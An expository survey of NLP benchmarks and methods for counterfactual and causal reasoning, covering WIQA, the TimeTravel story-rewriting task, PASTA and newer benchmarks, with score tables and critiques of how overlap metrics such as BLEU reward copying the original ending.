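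WIQA's paragraphs describe ordinary processes as they normally work, so they usually agree with a model's stored knowledge. This makes WIQA a poor test of whether a model will follow a text that contradicts that knowledge.

### Spotting "no effect" without reading

The most surprising result in the table is that BERT scored 84.2% on no-effect questions without the paragraph. Its input was only a change and an effect, such as more wildfires and more erosion by the ocean.

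A bias towards that answer could explain part of this. Rajagopal and colleagues later trained their own model with the change hidden, so it could not determine whether the change was relevant to the effect. It still got 78.4% of the no-effect questions right, but only about 21% of the others. Answering "no effect" most of the time would produce similar scores.

But bias cannot fully explain BERT's results. Without the paragraph, BERT got about half of the questions with an effect right, so it answered "no effect" to at most about half of them. It gave that answer to 84.2% of the questions where "no effect" was correct. Something in the two phrases must have helped it distinguish these questions, and the obvious candidate is a mismatch of topic. The changes in no-effect questions come from other paragraphs, so they are often about a different subject from the effect. A model can learn from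 the training questions that the answer is usually "no effect" when the subjects differ.

These questions are too easy to show whether a model knows which parts of a process a change leaves unaffected. Relying on the topic mismatch is in a sense good reasoning, since a person would also say, without needing the paragraph, that wildfires have little to do with waves wearing down rocks. A harder question would stay on the same topic, so that a model couldn't answer it by noticing a mismatch. It could ask, for example, whether the waves would be bigger if the rocks were softer.

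### Longer chains and contradictory answers

BERT's accuracy fell as the path from the change to the effect got longer. Zheng and Kordjamshidi give the figures, which are for questions that do have an effect:

| Accuracy (%) | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without the paragraph | 58.1 | 47.3 | 42.8 |
| BERT | 71.6 | 62.5 | 59.5 |

Tandon and colleagues give the example of a cloudy day, which leads directly to less sunshine and indirectly to less photosynthesis. They suggest that direct effects are easier because BERT's training text is more likely to mention them, whereas a model may have to work out indirect effects link by link. The gap between BERT with and without the paragraph also grows, from 13.5 points at one hop to 16.7 at three, so the paragraph helped most with the questions that BERT was least able to answer from stored knowledge.

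If a model reasons along the chain, its answers about the links should fit its answers about the whole. Tandon and colleagues measured this in two ways. Transitivity consistency is how often a model's answers about two-hop and three-hop effects agree with its own answers about the single hops. Disjunctive consistency is how often its answers about two opposite effects are compatible. If stronger wind leads to bigger waves, it should not also lead to smaller ones, so one answer must be "correct" and the other "opposite". Only two of the nine possible pairs of answers are consistent, so random guessing would pass 22% of the time.

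The models were much less consistent than people. If a model answers that wind makes waves bigger and also that it makes them smaller, at least one of those answers must be wrong, whatever wind does. Consistent answers aren't necessarily correct, since a model that got both directions backwards would count as perfectly consistent on the disjunctive measure.

### Raising the score

In 2020 and 2021, researchers raised the best score from 73.8% to just over 82%. Four of their systems took quite different approaches.

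#### Training on consistency

Asai and Hajishirzi (2020), in *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*, turned the consistency requirements into a training method. They found that RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more thorough pre-training, contradicted itself in 12.0% of the cases they checked. In one example, it predicted that a person would detect less sound whether their ears were more or less protected.

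Their method first adds 24,715 training questions. A symmetric question replaces a word in an existing question with its antonym and reverses the answer, so "more protected" becomes "less protected" and the answer "more" becomes "less". A transitive question joins two existing ones. For example, if a tsunami makes wood more moist, and moister wood means more weathering, then a tsunami means more weathering.

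The second part of the method is a penalty during training when the model's probabilities do not fit together. For a transitive trio it is

penalty = |log p₁ + log p₂ − log p₃|

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the model gives to the right answers about the two links, and p₃ is the probability it gives to the right answer about the whole chain. If the model is 90% sure of each link but only 50% sure of the chain, the penalty is |log 0.81 − log 0.5|, or about 0.48. It disappears if the model's confidence in the chain rises to 0.81.

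Contradictions fell from 12.0% to 5.8%. The added questions alone brought the figure down to 6.0%. Ordinary augmentation, which paraphrases words without using logic, did not reduce contradictions. Accuracy rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%. Evidently, consistency could not fix most of RoBERTa's mistakes, and some of its answers may have become consistently wrong.

The method helped much more when training data was scarce. With a fifth of the training questions, it raised accuracy on the development set from 61.1% to 73.9%.

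#### Predicting an explanation

Rajagopal and colleagues trained a system called QUARTET to explain its answers. The crowdworkers had matched steps in their graphs to sentences in the paragraph, so each path can also serve as an explanation. For a question about ears with less protection, the explanation would be that more sound enters the ear, so more hits the eardrum, so the person detects more.

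QUARTET uses BERT to predict four things together: the first supporting sentence, the second supporting sentence, the direction in which the change affects them, and the answer. The four predictions share most of the network, so training on the explanation also affects the part that produces the answer. QUARTET's accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 75.2% for BERT trained on the same questions. The biggest gain was on out-of-paragraph questions, from 53.6% to 65.7%.

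QUARTET picked the right first sentence 69% of the time and the right second one 66% of the time. Rajagopal and colleagues judged 22% of the explanations marked wrong to be reasonable alternatives. QUARTET predicts the answer alongside the explanation and doesn't calculate one from the other, so even a good explanation may not be how it reached its answer.

Some errors came from missing background knowledge. QUARTET answered "no effect" when asked whether less outside noise would give a camper more energy. When Rajagopal and colleagues added a sentence saying that sleep requires quiet, the model shifted towards the right answer.

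#### Generating the missing links

In *EIGEN*, Madaan, Rajagopal and colleagues (2020) tried to supply such links automatically by training GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, on WIQA's influence graphs. Given a paragraph, an event, a type of influence and a number of hops, the model generates another event that fits. For a paragraph on photosynthesis and the event "more sunlight", it could produce "cloudy skies" as something that hurts that event, or "plants grow taller" as something the event helps two hops later.

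For each WIQA question, EIGEN generates events forwards from the change and backwards from the effect to try to connect the two. BERT then receives these events along with the paragraph. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 76.9% overall, from 59.5% to 68.3% on three-hop questions, where generated links should help most, and from 56.1% to 64.0% on out-of-paragraph questions.

But accuracy on in-paragraph questions fell from 79.7% to 73.6%. The generated text may have been a distraction when the paragraph already contained the information needed to answer. When Madaan and colleagues checked 100 generated events, about 30 were unrelated to the expected event.

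#### Filtering words and pairs of words

Zheng and Kordjamshidi's relational gating network starts from the vectors that RoBERTa produces for each word. It scores the words for importance and keeps the top ten from the question and the top ten from the paragraph. It then forms all 190 possible pairs of these twenty words, scores the pairs, and keeps the top ten. The pairs are meant to capture relations that neither word conveys alone, as "animals" and "frogs" together can convey that animals hunt frogs. A further step matches question words to paragraph words, since a question may use "bee" where the paragraph uses "insect".

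This scored 80.2% on the original test set. A version based on a larger RoBERTa scored 82.5% on the downloadable test set. Removing the scoring of pairs lowered the development set score by about three points, and removing both kinds of scoring lowered it by about five.

Zheng and Kordjamshidi attribute some of the improvement to out-of-paragraph questions, where the network saw the same kind of common knowledge many times in the data and "learns shortcuts". One of its errors also looks like a shortcut. When asked whether more fruit would lead to more plants, the network answered incorrectly because the last step of the paragraph was "The plant dies". It gave the word "dies" a high score and treated it as a strong negative influence, although the fruit had already released its seeds.

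| System | What it adds | Original test set (%) | Downloadable test set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | | 73.8 | |
| EIGEN | Generated influences | 76.9 | |
| Logic-guided training | Consistent extra questions and a penalty | 78.5 | |
| QUARTET | Explanations | | 82.1 |
| Relational gating | Scores for words and pairs | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| People | | 96.3 | 96.3 |

Small differences in this table mean little. The table lists QUARTET in the last column, as Zheng and Kordjamshidi do, but Rajagopal and colleagues report a test set of about 2,500 questions, not 3,003. Baseline scores also vary between papers. Zheng and Kordjamshidi list plain RoBERTa at 74.8% on the original test set, while Asai and Hajishirzi report 77.5%. That 2.7-point difference is nearly three times the gain from logic-guided training.

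### What about current models?

There seems to be no published WIQA score for any model from 2025 or 2026, and the 82.5% from 2021 may still be the highest on record. That score is about 14 points below human performance, but the systems tested then were tiny by present standards, and current models would very likely do better.

A new score would also be hard to interpret, because WIQA has become training material. Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow instructions by training it on many tasks written as prompts. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for P3* lists WIQA among the multiple-choice datasets in P3, the Public Pool of Prompts, a public collection used for this purpose. The list includes both training and evaluation datasets, so it does not by itself prove that any particular model trained on WIQA. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger collection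 from Google that includes all the datasets in P3, presumably including WIQA, though the paper doesn't single it out.

A model trained on WIQA's training set could have learned that a change of topic means "no effect", or that "more" usually goes with "more". It might then do well on the test questions even if it had never seen them. To find out what a current model can do, researchers would need new questions in which these cues lead to the wrong answer.

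### Newer tests

Recent benchmarks have moved away from WIQA's format. *STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand procedures without asking what-if questions. It uses 6,885 sets of instructions from the website wikiHow, and its tasks include finding a step that doesn't belong and putting shuffled steps back in order. The best model at ordering, GPT-5.6-sol, recovered the exact order for 63.0% of the procedures. For procedures with nine or more steps, the best result was 33.1%.

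A model can hardly trace a change through a process if it doesn't know the order of events, but this result may overstate that weakness because the scoring is strict. A model that swaps two steps fails even if they could go in either order. When GPT-5.6-sol wrote complete procedures itself, an automatic judge found no critical mistake in 92.1% of them. Writing a workable procedure is probably closer to what WIQA requires than recovering an exact order.

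In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ask what-if questions without providing a paragraph or a fixed set of answers. Their benchmark, WhatIfBench, has 220 questions based on sources such as the *xkcd* What If site and an alternate history forum. They give the example of what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Different answers to such a question can be equally good, so the researchers grade the reasoning rather than the conclusion.

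WIQA compares a model's answers with a graph that people drew beforehand, while WhatIfBench uses a second language model, GPT-5.4, to draw a graph from the answer of the model being tested. GPT-5.4 breaks the answer into claims, links them with causal arrows and checks each arrow. Half of the final score is the share of arrows that pass. The other half depends on how well the answer meets requirements specific to the question, such as staying faithful to the premise and covering the main mechanisms.

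GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. GPT-5.5's causal arrows scored higher on science and technology (72.8) than on history and society (57.4). Wang and colleagues conclude that fluent stories often hide fragile reasoning. The arrow score is limited evidence for that, because the judge passes an arrow if the answer states the causal link clearly, whether or not the link is real, and can fail a sensible step that the answer leaves implicit. The judge also comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, which may have helped that model's score.

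### Is WIQA counterfactual?

Rajagopal and colleagues call WIQA's task counterfactual reasoning because it asks what would happen in an alternative world where the change occurred. The label has some merit. The paragraph describes wind creating waves, and a question may suppose that the wind isn't blowing. To answer it, the reader imagines a situation that differs from the description only in that respect and works out the consequences, much as Lewis does with kangaroos that have no tails.

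But a counterfactual question is about what would have happened, and in WIQA nothing has happened yet. The erosion paragraph isn't about a particular beach in a particular winter. It describes how erosion works in general, so the question belongs to the second of Pearl's three levels, intervention. It asks whether this difference is positive, negative or zero:

E[erosion | do(storm)] − E[erosion | do(no storm)]

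Here E stands for the average amount. WIQA never asks how large the difference is.

Even this may overstate what WIQA tests, because its questions run from causes to effects. A model could answer many of them just from knowing which events tend to occur together, such as storms and erosion. A test that separated intervention from association would need questions about things that occur together without one causing the other, and WIQA has no category of such questions. For example, a falling barometer often comes before a storm, and so before erosion, but pushing the needle down by hand would not cause erosion.

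We could make the erosion question counterfactual by adding an outcome. Suppose that storms hit a beach last winter and the rocks did not wear down at all. Would they have worn down if the wind had been a little stronger? The outcome suggests that something was protecting the rocks, perhaps a sea wall, and inferring this is Pearl's abduction step. The best answer is probably no, even though stronger wind generally means more erosion. WIQA's questions never include an outcome, so they cannot test whether a model would take such protection into account.

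When an effect has the same direction in every case, we can answer part of a counterfactual question without abduction. If storms never reduce erosion, then a beach that lost rock in a storm would not have lost more without it. But we still wouldn't know whether it would have lost less. Similarly, knowing that a drug never does harm doesn't tell a doctor whether a patient would have recovered without it.

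## Rewriting a story ending with the fewest edits: the TimeTravel benchmark

Each question in TimeTravel, the benchmark from Qin and colleagues, starts from a complete short story, so it always includes an outcome, unlike WIQA's questions. One event near the start changes, and the model has to rewrite the ending to fit, altering as little of it as possible.

### The task

Each story has five sentences. The premise, s₁, introduces the characters or the setting, s₂ adds an initial event or circumstance, and s₃ to s₅ are the ending. The model also gets a counterfactual sentence, s₂′, which contradicts s₂. It has to write a new ending, s₃′ to s₅′, that makes sense after s₁ and s₂′ and changes the original ending as little as possible.

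In one of the stories, Ana has just had a baby girl (s₁). The rest goes like this, in slightly shortened form:

| | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Second sentence | Ana wants the girl to have pierced ears. | Ana dislikes the idea of piercing her ears. |
| Third | She takes the baby to a studio for the piercing. | She decides not to go to the studio. |
| Fourth | She puts tiny diamond studs in the holes. | She puts tiny diamond stickers on the baby's ear. |
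| Fifth | Ana loves the earrings. | Ana loves the fake earrings. |

The new ending has to drop the visit to the studio, and also the studs, because studs need pierced ears. It can keep the diamonds and Ana's delight. The last sentence changes by only one word, "fake".

### How crowdworkers built the dataset

The stories come from ROCStories, an earlier collection of about 100,000 everyday stories written by crowdworkers. Qin and colleagues turned them into TimeTravel in two stages, with different workers for each.

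In the first stage, a worker read a story and wrote s₂′. This sentence had to stay on the topic of s₂, follow coherently from s₁, and make at least one sentence of the ending no longer appropriate. In the second stage, another worker checked that s₂′ met these requirements and then edited the ending as little as possible to make the story coherent again. If s₂′ failed the check, that worker rewrote it and someone else edited the ending.

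Because s₂′ must conflict with some part of the ending, a model that leaves the ending exactly as it was should always be wrong.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Editing for Counterfactual Stories*, give the size of each part of the dataset:

| | Counterfactual sentences | Rewritten endings |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 96,867 | 16,752 |
| Development | 1,871 | 5,613 |
| Test | 1,871 | 7,484 |

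TimeTravel contains 29,849 rewritten endings. Another 80,115 training counterfactuals have no rewritten ending, and Qin and colleagues included them so that researchers could train models on the task without worked examples. Each test counterfactual has four endings written by people. A program compares a model's ending with three of them, called references, and scores the fourth in the same way to show how well a person would do.

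### Why ask for the fewest edits?

A fluent text generator can continue a story from s₁ and s₂′ without using the old ending. Qin and colleagues wanted to test whether a model can also identify what they call causal invariance, the aspects of later events that stay the same when the earlier event changes. They argue that a model can make minimal edits only if it can distinguish the events in the ending that depended on s₂ from those that would have happened anyway, and that information about which events usually occur together is not enough for this.

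Qin and colleagues had models write an ending instead of choosing one because they hoped this would make it harder to succeed by exploiting accidental patterns in the data. Models often do well on multiple-choice tests that way, as BERT did with the no-effect questions in WIQA.

Chen and colleagues explain causal invariance with a story about Kelly, who plays a Mario game, finally beats the last level and is happy. In the counterfactual version, she never beats the game. She still plays every level up to the last one, so that part is invariant, but she doesn't beat the last level and ends up sad.

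They also express the task as a causal model with three parts: the premise together with unstated common knowledge (Z), the second sentence (X) and the ending (Y). Z influences both X and Y, and X influences Y. Replacing s₂ with s₂′ is an intervention on X, which removes the arrow from Z to X. Since nobody can list all the common knowledge in Z, Chen and colleagues assume that the premise is the only part of it they need to consider. The probability of an ending is then

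P(ending | s₁, do(s₂′)) = P(ending | s₁, s₂′)

The right-hand side is the probability of the ending given the new opening, which any language model can estimate. The old ending doesn't appear in it, so the formula belongs to Pearl's intervention level rather than the counterfactual level. Information about the characters from the old ending can affect the rewrite only through the requirement to make few edits. This requirement in effect replaces abduction, because keeping the old text also keeps the information in it.

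### Does the smallest edit describe the closest world?

The fewest-edits rule resembles the possible-worlds idea of changing no more than the supposition requires, but it counts changes to words rather than to the events that determine which world is closest. The two can disagree in at least three ways.

A sentence from the original ending can still be possible after the story changes without being what would have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Pavel Tichý. Jones always wears his hat when it rains, and in dry weather he wears it at random. Today it is raining and he is wearing his hat. It sounds false to say that he would have been wearing it if it had not been raining, because he might not have. If this were a story and we changed the weather to dry, someone making minimal edits would leave his hat on, because they keep everything that is still possible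 and people do wear hats on dry days. Causal invariance would not justify keeping the hat, because it covers only details that did not depend on the rain.

The rule can also favor adding a convenient event that preserves the original outcome. If President Nixon had pressed the button, the smallest edit to the history books would be to add a sentence about a broken wire. Ana's diamond stickers are a milder case. If she disliked the idea of piercing, her daughter's ears might well have stayed bare, but the stickers let the writer keep the diamonds and the happy last sentence.

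Finally, a rewritten ending can keep much of the original wording but drop a fact that should still hold. Girard and Piccardi (2026), in *DTO*, reproduce a TimeTravel story whose narrator goes to the park in nice weather, starts sneezing within minutes and has to go home because of allergies. In the counterfactual, the weather is too rainy for a walk. In the crowdworker's ending, the narrator gets soaked within minutes and has to go home because of wet clothes. Rain might keep the pollen down, but it would not stop the narrator from having allergies, and someone thinking about causes might have mentioned both the allergies and the wet clothes.

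*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026) includes a more extreme example. In the original story, Kimmy and her classmates land in Paris, look forward to seeing museums and churches, and spend lots of time shopping. In the counterfactual, the plane crashes and kills everyone. The crowdworker's new ending kept much of the original wording but none of the original events, saying that Kimmy had just wanted to see the museums and churches and that her parents spent a lot of time planning her funeral.

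*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of model behaviour, criticises another dataset with human-written edits. It argues that comparing a model's edits with people's minimal edits measures how well the model mimics human editing, not whether it gets the causal effects right. The same seems true of scoring against TimeTravel's references. They are a fair guide when each event in the ending is either impossible after s₂′ or clearly unrelated to it, but a poor one when the change only makes an event less likely.

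### Are five-sentence stories too easy?

Raghavan and colleagues object that the stories are simple causal chains, often with a single character. A writer can revise such an ending in order, checking each sentence against the one before, but events in real situations often have more complicated causes.

Story length also matters. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, used counterfactual rewriting to create plot holes. They had a model rewrite a story so that a fact from its first act was false, then joined the original first act to the rest of the rewritten story. They tested whether models noticed the resulting contradiction. In the rewrite, changing one fact may require changing others, such as a character's name when their nationality changes. The main set of stories averages 731 words. On a second set, averaging 2,703 words, almost all the models performed close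 to chance when asked whether a story contained a plot hole.

The models were from early 2025 or before, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, so current ones may do better. Rewriting an ending is a different task from finding a plot hole, but it does require noticing which old sentences no longer fit, and this is presumably easier with five sentences than with two hundred.

Short stories are hard to grade, though, because they leave so much out. Liu and colleagues gave three annotators a story in which Evan goes to buy a bicycle but forgets his money, then looks around for something else he could afford. Two annotators gave the story the top mark for logic. One of them reasoned that Evan had forgotten only the large sum for the bicycle and still had his everyday money. The third gave it the lowest mark, because someone with no money can't afford anything.

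### Fourteen models, and what each could see

Qin and colleagues tested GPT and two sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2018 and 2019. They prepared these models in five ways but did not use the reconstruction method with GPT, which gave 14 versions in all.

| Method | Extra training | What the model reads in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | None | s₁ and s₂′ |
| Fine-tuned | Predict the text of ROCStories stories | s₁ and s₂′ |
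| Fine-tuned with counterfactuals | The same, and also predict s₂′ from s₁ | s₁ and s₂′ |
| Reconstruction | Read a whole story, then its premise and a placeholder, and reproduce the ending; also predict s₂′ from s₁ | The whole original story, then s₁ and s₂′ |
| Supervised | Predict the human-written new ending | The whole original story, then s₁ and s₂′ |

The zero-shot and fine-tuned models continue a story from a new opening without being given the old ending, so they could only preserve it by chance.

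The reconstruction models do see the old ending, but they train without any examples of rewriting. During training, a placeholder stands where the counterfactual sentence would go, and the model learns to repeat the original ending. In the test, the counterfactual sentence s₂′ replaces the placeholder. The model is meant to stay close to the old ending but adjust it to the new sentence.

Only the supervised models learn from people's rewrites. Their training maximises

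log p(s₃′, s₄′, s₅′ | s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄, s₅, s₂′)

which is the log probability that the model gives to the crowdworker's new ending after reading the original story and the counterfactual.

### What human raters thought

Two crowdworkers rated each of 100 endings from each model and 100 written by people. They scored, on a three-point scale, how well the ending fit the details of the premise, how relevant its plot was to the original ending, and how well it reflected the changes caused by the counterfactual.

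| Average rating (1–3) | Premise | Original plot | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, zero-shot | 2.44 | 1.62 | 2.05 |
| GPT-2 medium, fine-tuned | 2.58 | 1.79 | 2.07 |
| GPT-2 medium, fine-tuned with counterfactuals | 2.40 | 1.65 | 1.95 |
| GPT-2 medium, reconstruction | 2.78 | 2.60 | 1.66 |
| GPT, supervised | 2.63 | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| GPT-2 small, supervised | 2.71 | 2.65 | 1.63 |
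| GPT-2 medium, supervised | 2.75 | 2.62 | 1.82 |
| People | 2.83 | 2.55 | 2.52 |

People scored 2.52 for respecting the counterfactual, and the best model scored 2.07. The supervised models scored between 1.46 and 1.82, even though they had trained on more than 16,000 examples of the task. They kept slightly closer to the original plot than people did, but this doesn't show greater skill, because people had to give up some of the plot to make the new story work.

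Qin and colleagues found the weak supervised scores surprising. They suggested that these models copied or paraphrased the old ending without taking the counterfactual into account, and that more training pairs would not solve the problem. Adding the extra counterfactual sentences to fine-tuning lowered the score from 2.07 to 1.95. The raters agreed only moderately, so a difference this small may not mean much.

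The fine-tuned model's score of 2.07 is also less impressive than it looks, because a model that has never seen the old ending cannot copy it and so is less likely to contradict the new opening. When judges compared the two medium GPT-2 models directly on the counterfactual, they preferred the fine-tuned model to the supervised one by 38.5% to 19%, and considered the two equally bad in nearly 40% of cases. On the original plot, they preferred the supervised model by 58.5% to 12.5%. None of the models both followed the change and kept what it left unaffected.

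#### Rob and the guitar

One of the stories illustrates copying. Rob is playing in his middle school soccer team's first game of the season. He trips over another player, who gets mad, but Rob apologises, stays calm and goes on to play the best game of his life. In the counterfactual, Rob starts learning the guitar when he graduates from middle school.

In the supervised GPT-2's version, Rob "accidentally tripped over the guitar during the song". The "other person" is mad. Rob apologises and stays calm, as before, and ends up playing "the best song of his life".

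The model replaced the player with a guitar and the game with a song, and left almost everything else alone. These edits fit the story's new subject, music. But the story no longer has another player, so it is unclear who is angry, or why anyone would be angry that Rob tripped over a guitar.

The model fine-tuned with counterfactuals wrote an ending in which Rob takes lessons for years and becomes a famous guitarist. This ending makes sense but has nothing to do with the original. A good rewrite could have kept much more of the original by having Rob knock over another guitarist's music stand at his first concert, apologise, and then play better than he ever has.

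### Why copying scores so well

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers usually rely on overlap metrics. BLEU-4 measures how many of the one- to four-word sequences in a model's ending also appear in the references. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. Both run from 0 to 100 here, and a higher score is supposed to mean a better ending.

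| | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Human rating for the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, supervised | 80.1 | 75.0 | 1.46 |
| GPT-2 medium, supervised | 76.6 | 74.4 | 1.82 |
| GPT-2 medium, reconstruction | 76.6 | 71.4 | 1.66 |
| People | 65.1 | 68.6 | 2.52 |
| GPT-2 medium, fine-tuned | 4.1 | 24.1 | 2.07 |

Supervised GPT has the highest BLEU score of all 14 models and the lowest human rating for respecting the counterfactual. Its BLEU score is 15 points higher than that of human rewrites. The reconstruction model, which was trained to repeat the old ending without any human rewrites, gets the same BLEU score as the supervised GPT-2 of the same size.

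The story about the park shows how this happens. The crowdworker's rainy ending has 29 words, and 21 of them appear in the same order in the original ending, including "Within minutes of getting there I" and "and I had to go back home". A model that left the original ending unchanged, with the narrator sneezing and no mention of getting wet, would therefore get a ROUGE-L of about 71. The ending "I got drenched before I reached the gate. I turned round and went home to dry off." fits the rain, but its ROUGE-L is about 13 because it shares only three words in the same order with the crowdworker's ending.

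That new ending ignores the instruction to make few edits, so it should lose some marks. But a copy of the old ending also scores higher than endings by people who follow the instruction. Suppose a crowdworker makes the reference by replacing six words of a 30-word ending. An exact copy of the old ending then differs from the reference in six places. If a second person replaces six other words, their version differs from the reference in 12 places. Even if both people replace the same six words, the second person's version beats the copy only where their replacements match. BLEU-4 penalizes differences more heavily, since one different word can break up to four runs of four words.

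Using three references helps somewhat, because a person's wording has more chances to match. But copying still has an advantage, because all three references are minimal edits of the same text.

Supervised models probably learn to copy for the same reason. They are trained to predict the reference ending word by word, and most of its words are already in the old ending. Girard and Piccardi observe that the necessary changes are small and localised, and that conventionally trained models tend to overlook them.

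#### How the metrics compare with human ratings

Qin and colleagues checked the metrics against human ratings of 800 endings. People wrote 300 of these, and five versions of the medium GPT-2 produced 100 each. A correlation of 1 means that a metric and the ratings rise together perfectly, and a negative correlation means that the metric tends to fall as the ratings rise.

| Correlation with human ratings | Premise | Original plot | Counterfactual |
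|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.26 | 0.68 | −0.18 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.32 | 0.75 | −0.14 |
| BERTScore | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

BLEU and ROUGE are good measures of how closely an ending follows the old plot, but endings with higher scores are slightly less likely to respect the counterfactual.

BERTScore compares texts using BERT's internal representations of the words, so paraphrases can still score well. It was the only kind of metric Qin and colleagues tried that correlated positively with the counterfactual ratings, but the correlation was weak. It also barely separates good endings from bad ones, with supervised GPT's endings scoring 64.2 and those written by people scoring 63.6.

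Chen and colleagues later found a positive correlation of 0.26 between BLEU and human ratings of coherence with the counterfactual. Their result probably differs from the earlier one because they compared different systems. Their human evaluation covered three systems that were not trained on human rewrites, with BLEU scores between 24 and 44, and human endings, which scored about 65. The best endings therefore also had the highest BLEU scores. BLEU can seem to measure coherence as long as none of the systems copies heavily from the original ending. Chen and colleagues proposed a separate score for coherence, and other researchers have since tried scores that reward an ending for differing from the original.

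### The same problem in newer models

Larger models can fail in the same way. Liu and colleagues trained three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families, on TimeTravel's human rewrites. They then had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rate the results from 1 to 3.

| | BLEU-4 before training | BLEU-4 after | Logic rating before | Logic rating after |
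|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 34.0 | 81.0 | 2.74 | 2.32 |
| Qwen 3 | 57.2 | 79.0 | 2.43 | 2.40 |
| Olmo 3 | 9.7 | 78.7 | 2.76 | 2.30 |

The crowdworkers' own endings had a logic rating of 2.88. In the story where Kimmy's plane crashes and everyone on board dies, the trained Llama repeated the original ending word for word, in which they go shopping in Paris.

Liu and colleagues also rated whether the events in a story connect sensibly and whether the story is as complete as the original, and they took the lowest of the three ratings as the overall score. Training raised this score for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. Copying an ending makes a story complete, even if the story makes no sense. The judge's logic ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with the median of the three human annotators, but the annotators agreed with one another on logic no better than that.

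Girard and Piccardi compared small trained models with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their best model, with about 0.4 billion parameters, reached a ROUGE-L of 61.5, against 46.9 for GPT-4o and 50.7 for Gemini with the most favourable prompts. This shows that the small model had learned to write like TimeTravel's crowdworkers, but it does not show that the model reasons better than GPT-4o. Part of the gap arose because GPT-4o tended to add details that were in neither the original ending nor the counterfactual.

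One of their examples shows that the scores can mislead on an individual story. In the original story, Julie scores her first goal and wins a soccer game. In the counterfactual, she is watching from the stands. With no worked example in its prompt, GPT-4o wrote an ending in which Julie cheers from the stands as her team wins, which got a ROUGE-L of 58.2. When the prompt included a similar story as an example, GPT-4o had Ashley pass "her" the ball, as if Julie were still on the field, and then ended the game in a tie. That ending got 66.7, the highest of the four that Girard and Piccardi compared.

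Both of these commercial models are now old, and newer ones would probably write better endings. They would not necessarily score higher, because an overlap metric penalises a sensible ending that uses different words from the reference.

### Changing something the story never states

*PASTA* (Ghosh, Koupaee and colleagues, 2022) introduced a related dataset, made from ROCStories, in which the counterfactual is about an unstated fact. In one story, Kate spills a soda in her mother's car, and a reader can infer that the lid was loose. The task is to revise the story so that a reader would infer that the lid was tight, again with minimal changes and without stating the new fact.

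PASTA has 10,743 examples, each with a story, an inferred fact, a contrary fact and a revised story. TimeTravel always changes the second sentence and leaves the premise alone, but in PASTA the change can affect any of the five sentences, so a model has to work out where in the story the fact matters.

Another example requires some arithmetic. Connor brings a dozen doughnuts to work, and people take one each until none are left for him. If he had only six coworkers, half the doughnuts would be left when he reached his desk, and he could eat one.

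In PASTA's task, a revision succeeds if it gives readers good evidence for the new fact. That evidence could be an effect of the fact, such as a soda that doesn't spill, or a cause of it, such as Kate pressing the lid down firmly. Changing the story to add a cause would be backtracking, so the task is not quite an intervention.

The original and revised stories in PASTA share 90% of their words on average, so overlap metrics have the same weakness here as in TimeTravel. Ghosh and colleagues noted that a small change of wording can make a story illogical while barely changing its score, and that a story often has valid revisions that differ from the reference, so they relied on human judges instead. The best model, a trained version of Google's T5, produced an acceptable revision 54% of the time. Its stories were logical in 84% of cases, but readers could infer the new fact in only 58.5%.

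## Methods for rewriting story endings

Most of the models that Qin and colleagues first tested on TimeTravel either copied the old ending or wrote a new one that was mostly unrelated to it. Later researchers looked for ways to choose which words of the old ending to keep. One method writes a new ending and revises it to be closer to the old one. Others blank out parts of the old ending and fill the gaps, edit it one word at a time, or train a model directly on a score for rewrites.

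### DeLorean: pulling a new ending towards the old one

A language model writes from left to right, so each word normally depends only on the text before it. *Back to the Future* (Qin, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeLorean, a method that also lets the old ending influence the new one. It uses an ordinary GPT-2 with 345 million parameters and needs no training, because it adjusts the text without changing the model's weights.

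Words cannot change gradually, so DeLorean works with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every word in its vocabulary before it converts them into probabilities. GPT-2 first continues the story from the premise and the counterfactual sentence, which gives a set of logits for each position in the ending. DeLorean then repeats four steps:

1. Backward pass. Calculate a loss that is high when the old ending's words have low probability, and shift the logits in the direction that lowers it.
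2. Forward pass. Go through the ending from left to right and have GPT-2 compute fresh logits for each position, based on the new opening and the current logits for the earlier positions.
3. Mixing. Average the two sets of logits at each position before moving on to the next.
4. Sampling. Draw a complete ending from the mixed logits and save it as a candidate.

For each position, the calculation is

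backward logits = current logits − λ × gradient of the loss

new logits = γ × forward logits + (1 − γ) × backward logits

where λ is the step size and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the new opening gets. The loss is a KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Since the old ending has exactly one word at each position, it reduces to the sum of −log P(old word) over all positions.

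In one story, Zeke dresses up as a skeleton for a Halloween party, and the counterfactual sentence gives the party a *Game of Thrones* theme. Suppose the only candidates for a word in the new ending are "Stark", a family name from the series, and "skeleton", and GPT-2 gives them logits of 2 and 0. "Skeleton" then has a probability of 0.12. With λ = 1, the backward pass moves the logits to 1.12 and 0.88. If the forward logits are still 2 and 0 and γ is 0.5, the mixed logits are 1.56 and 0.44, and the probability of "skeleton" rises to 0.25. "Stark" is still more likely. If GPT-2 had instead given the old word and the alternative equal probability, the same calculation would raise the old word from 0.50 to 0.62. DeLorean therefore tends to keep an old word unless the new opening makes another word clearly more likely.

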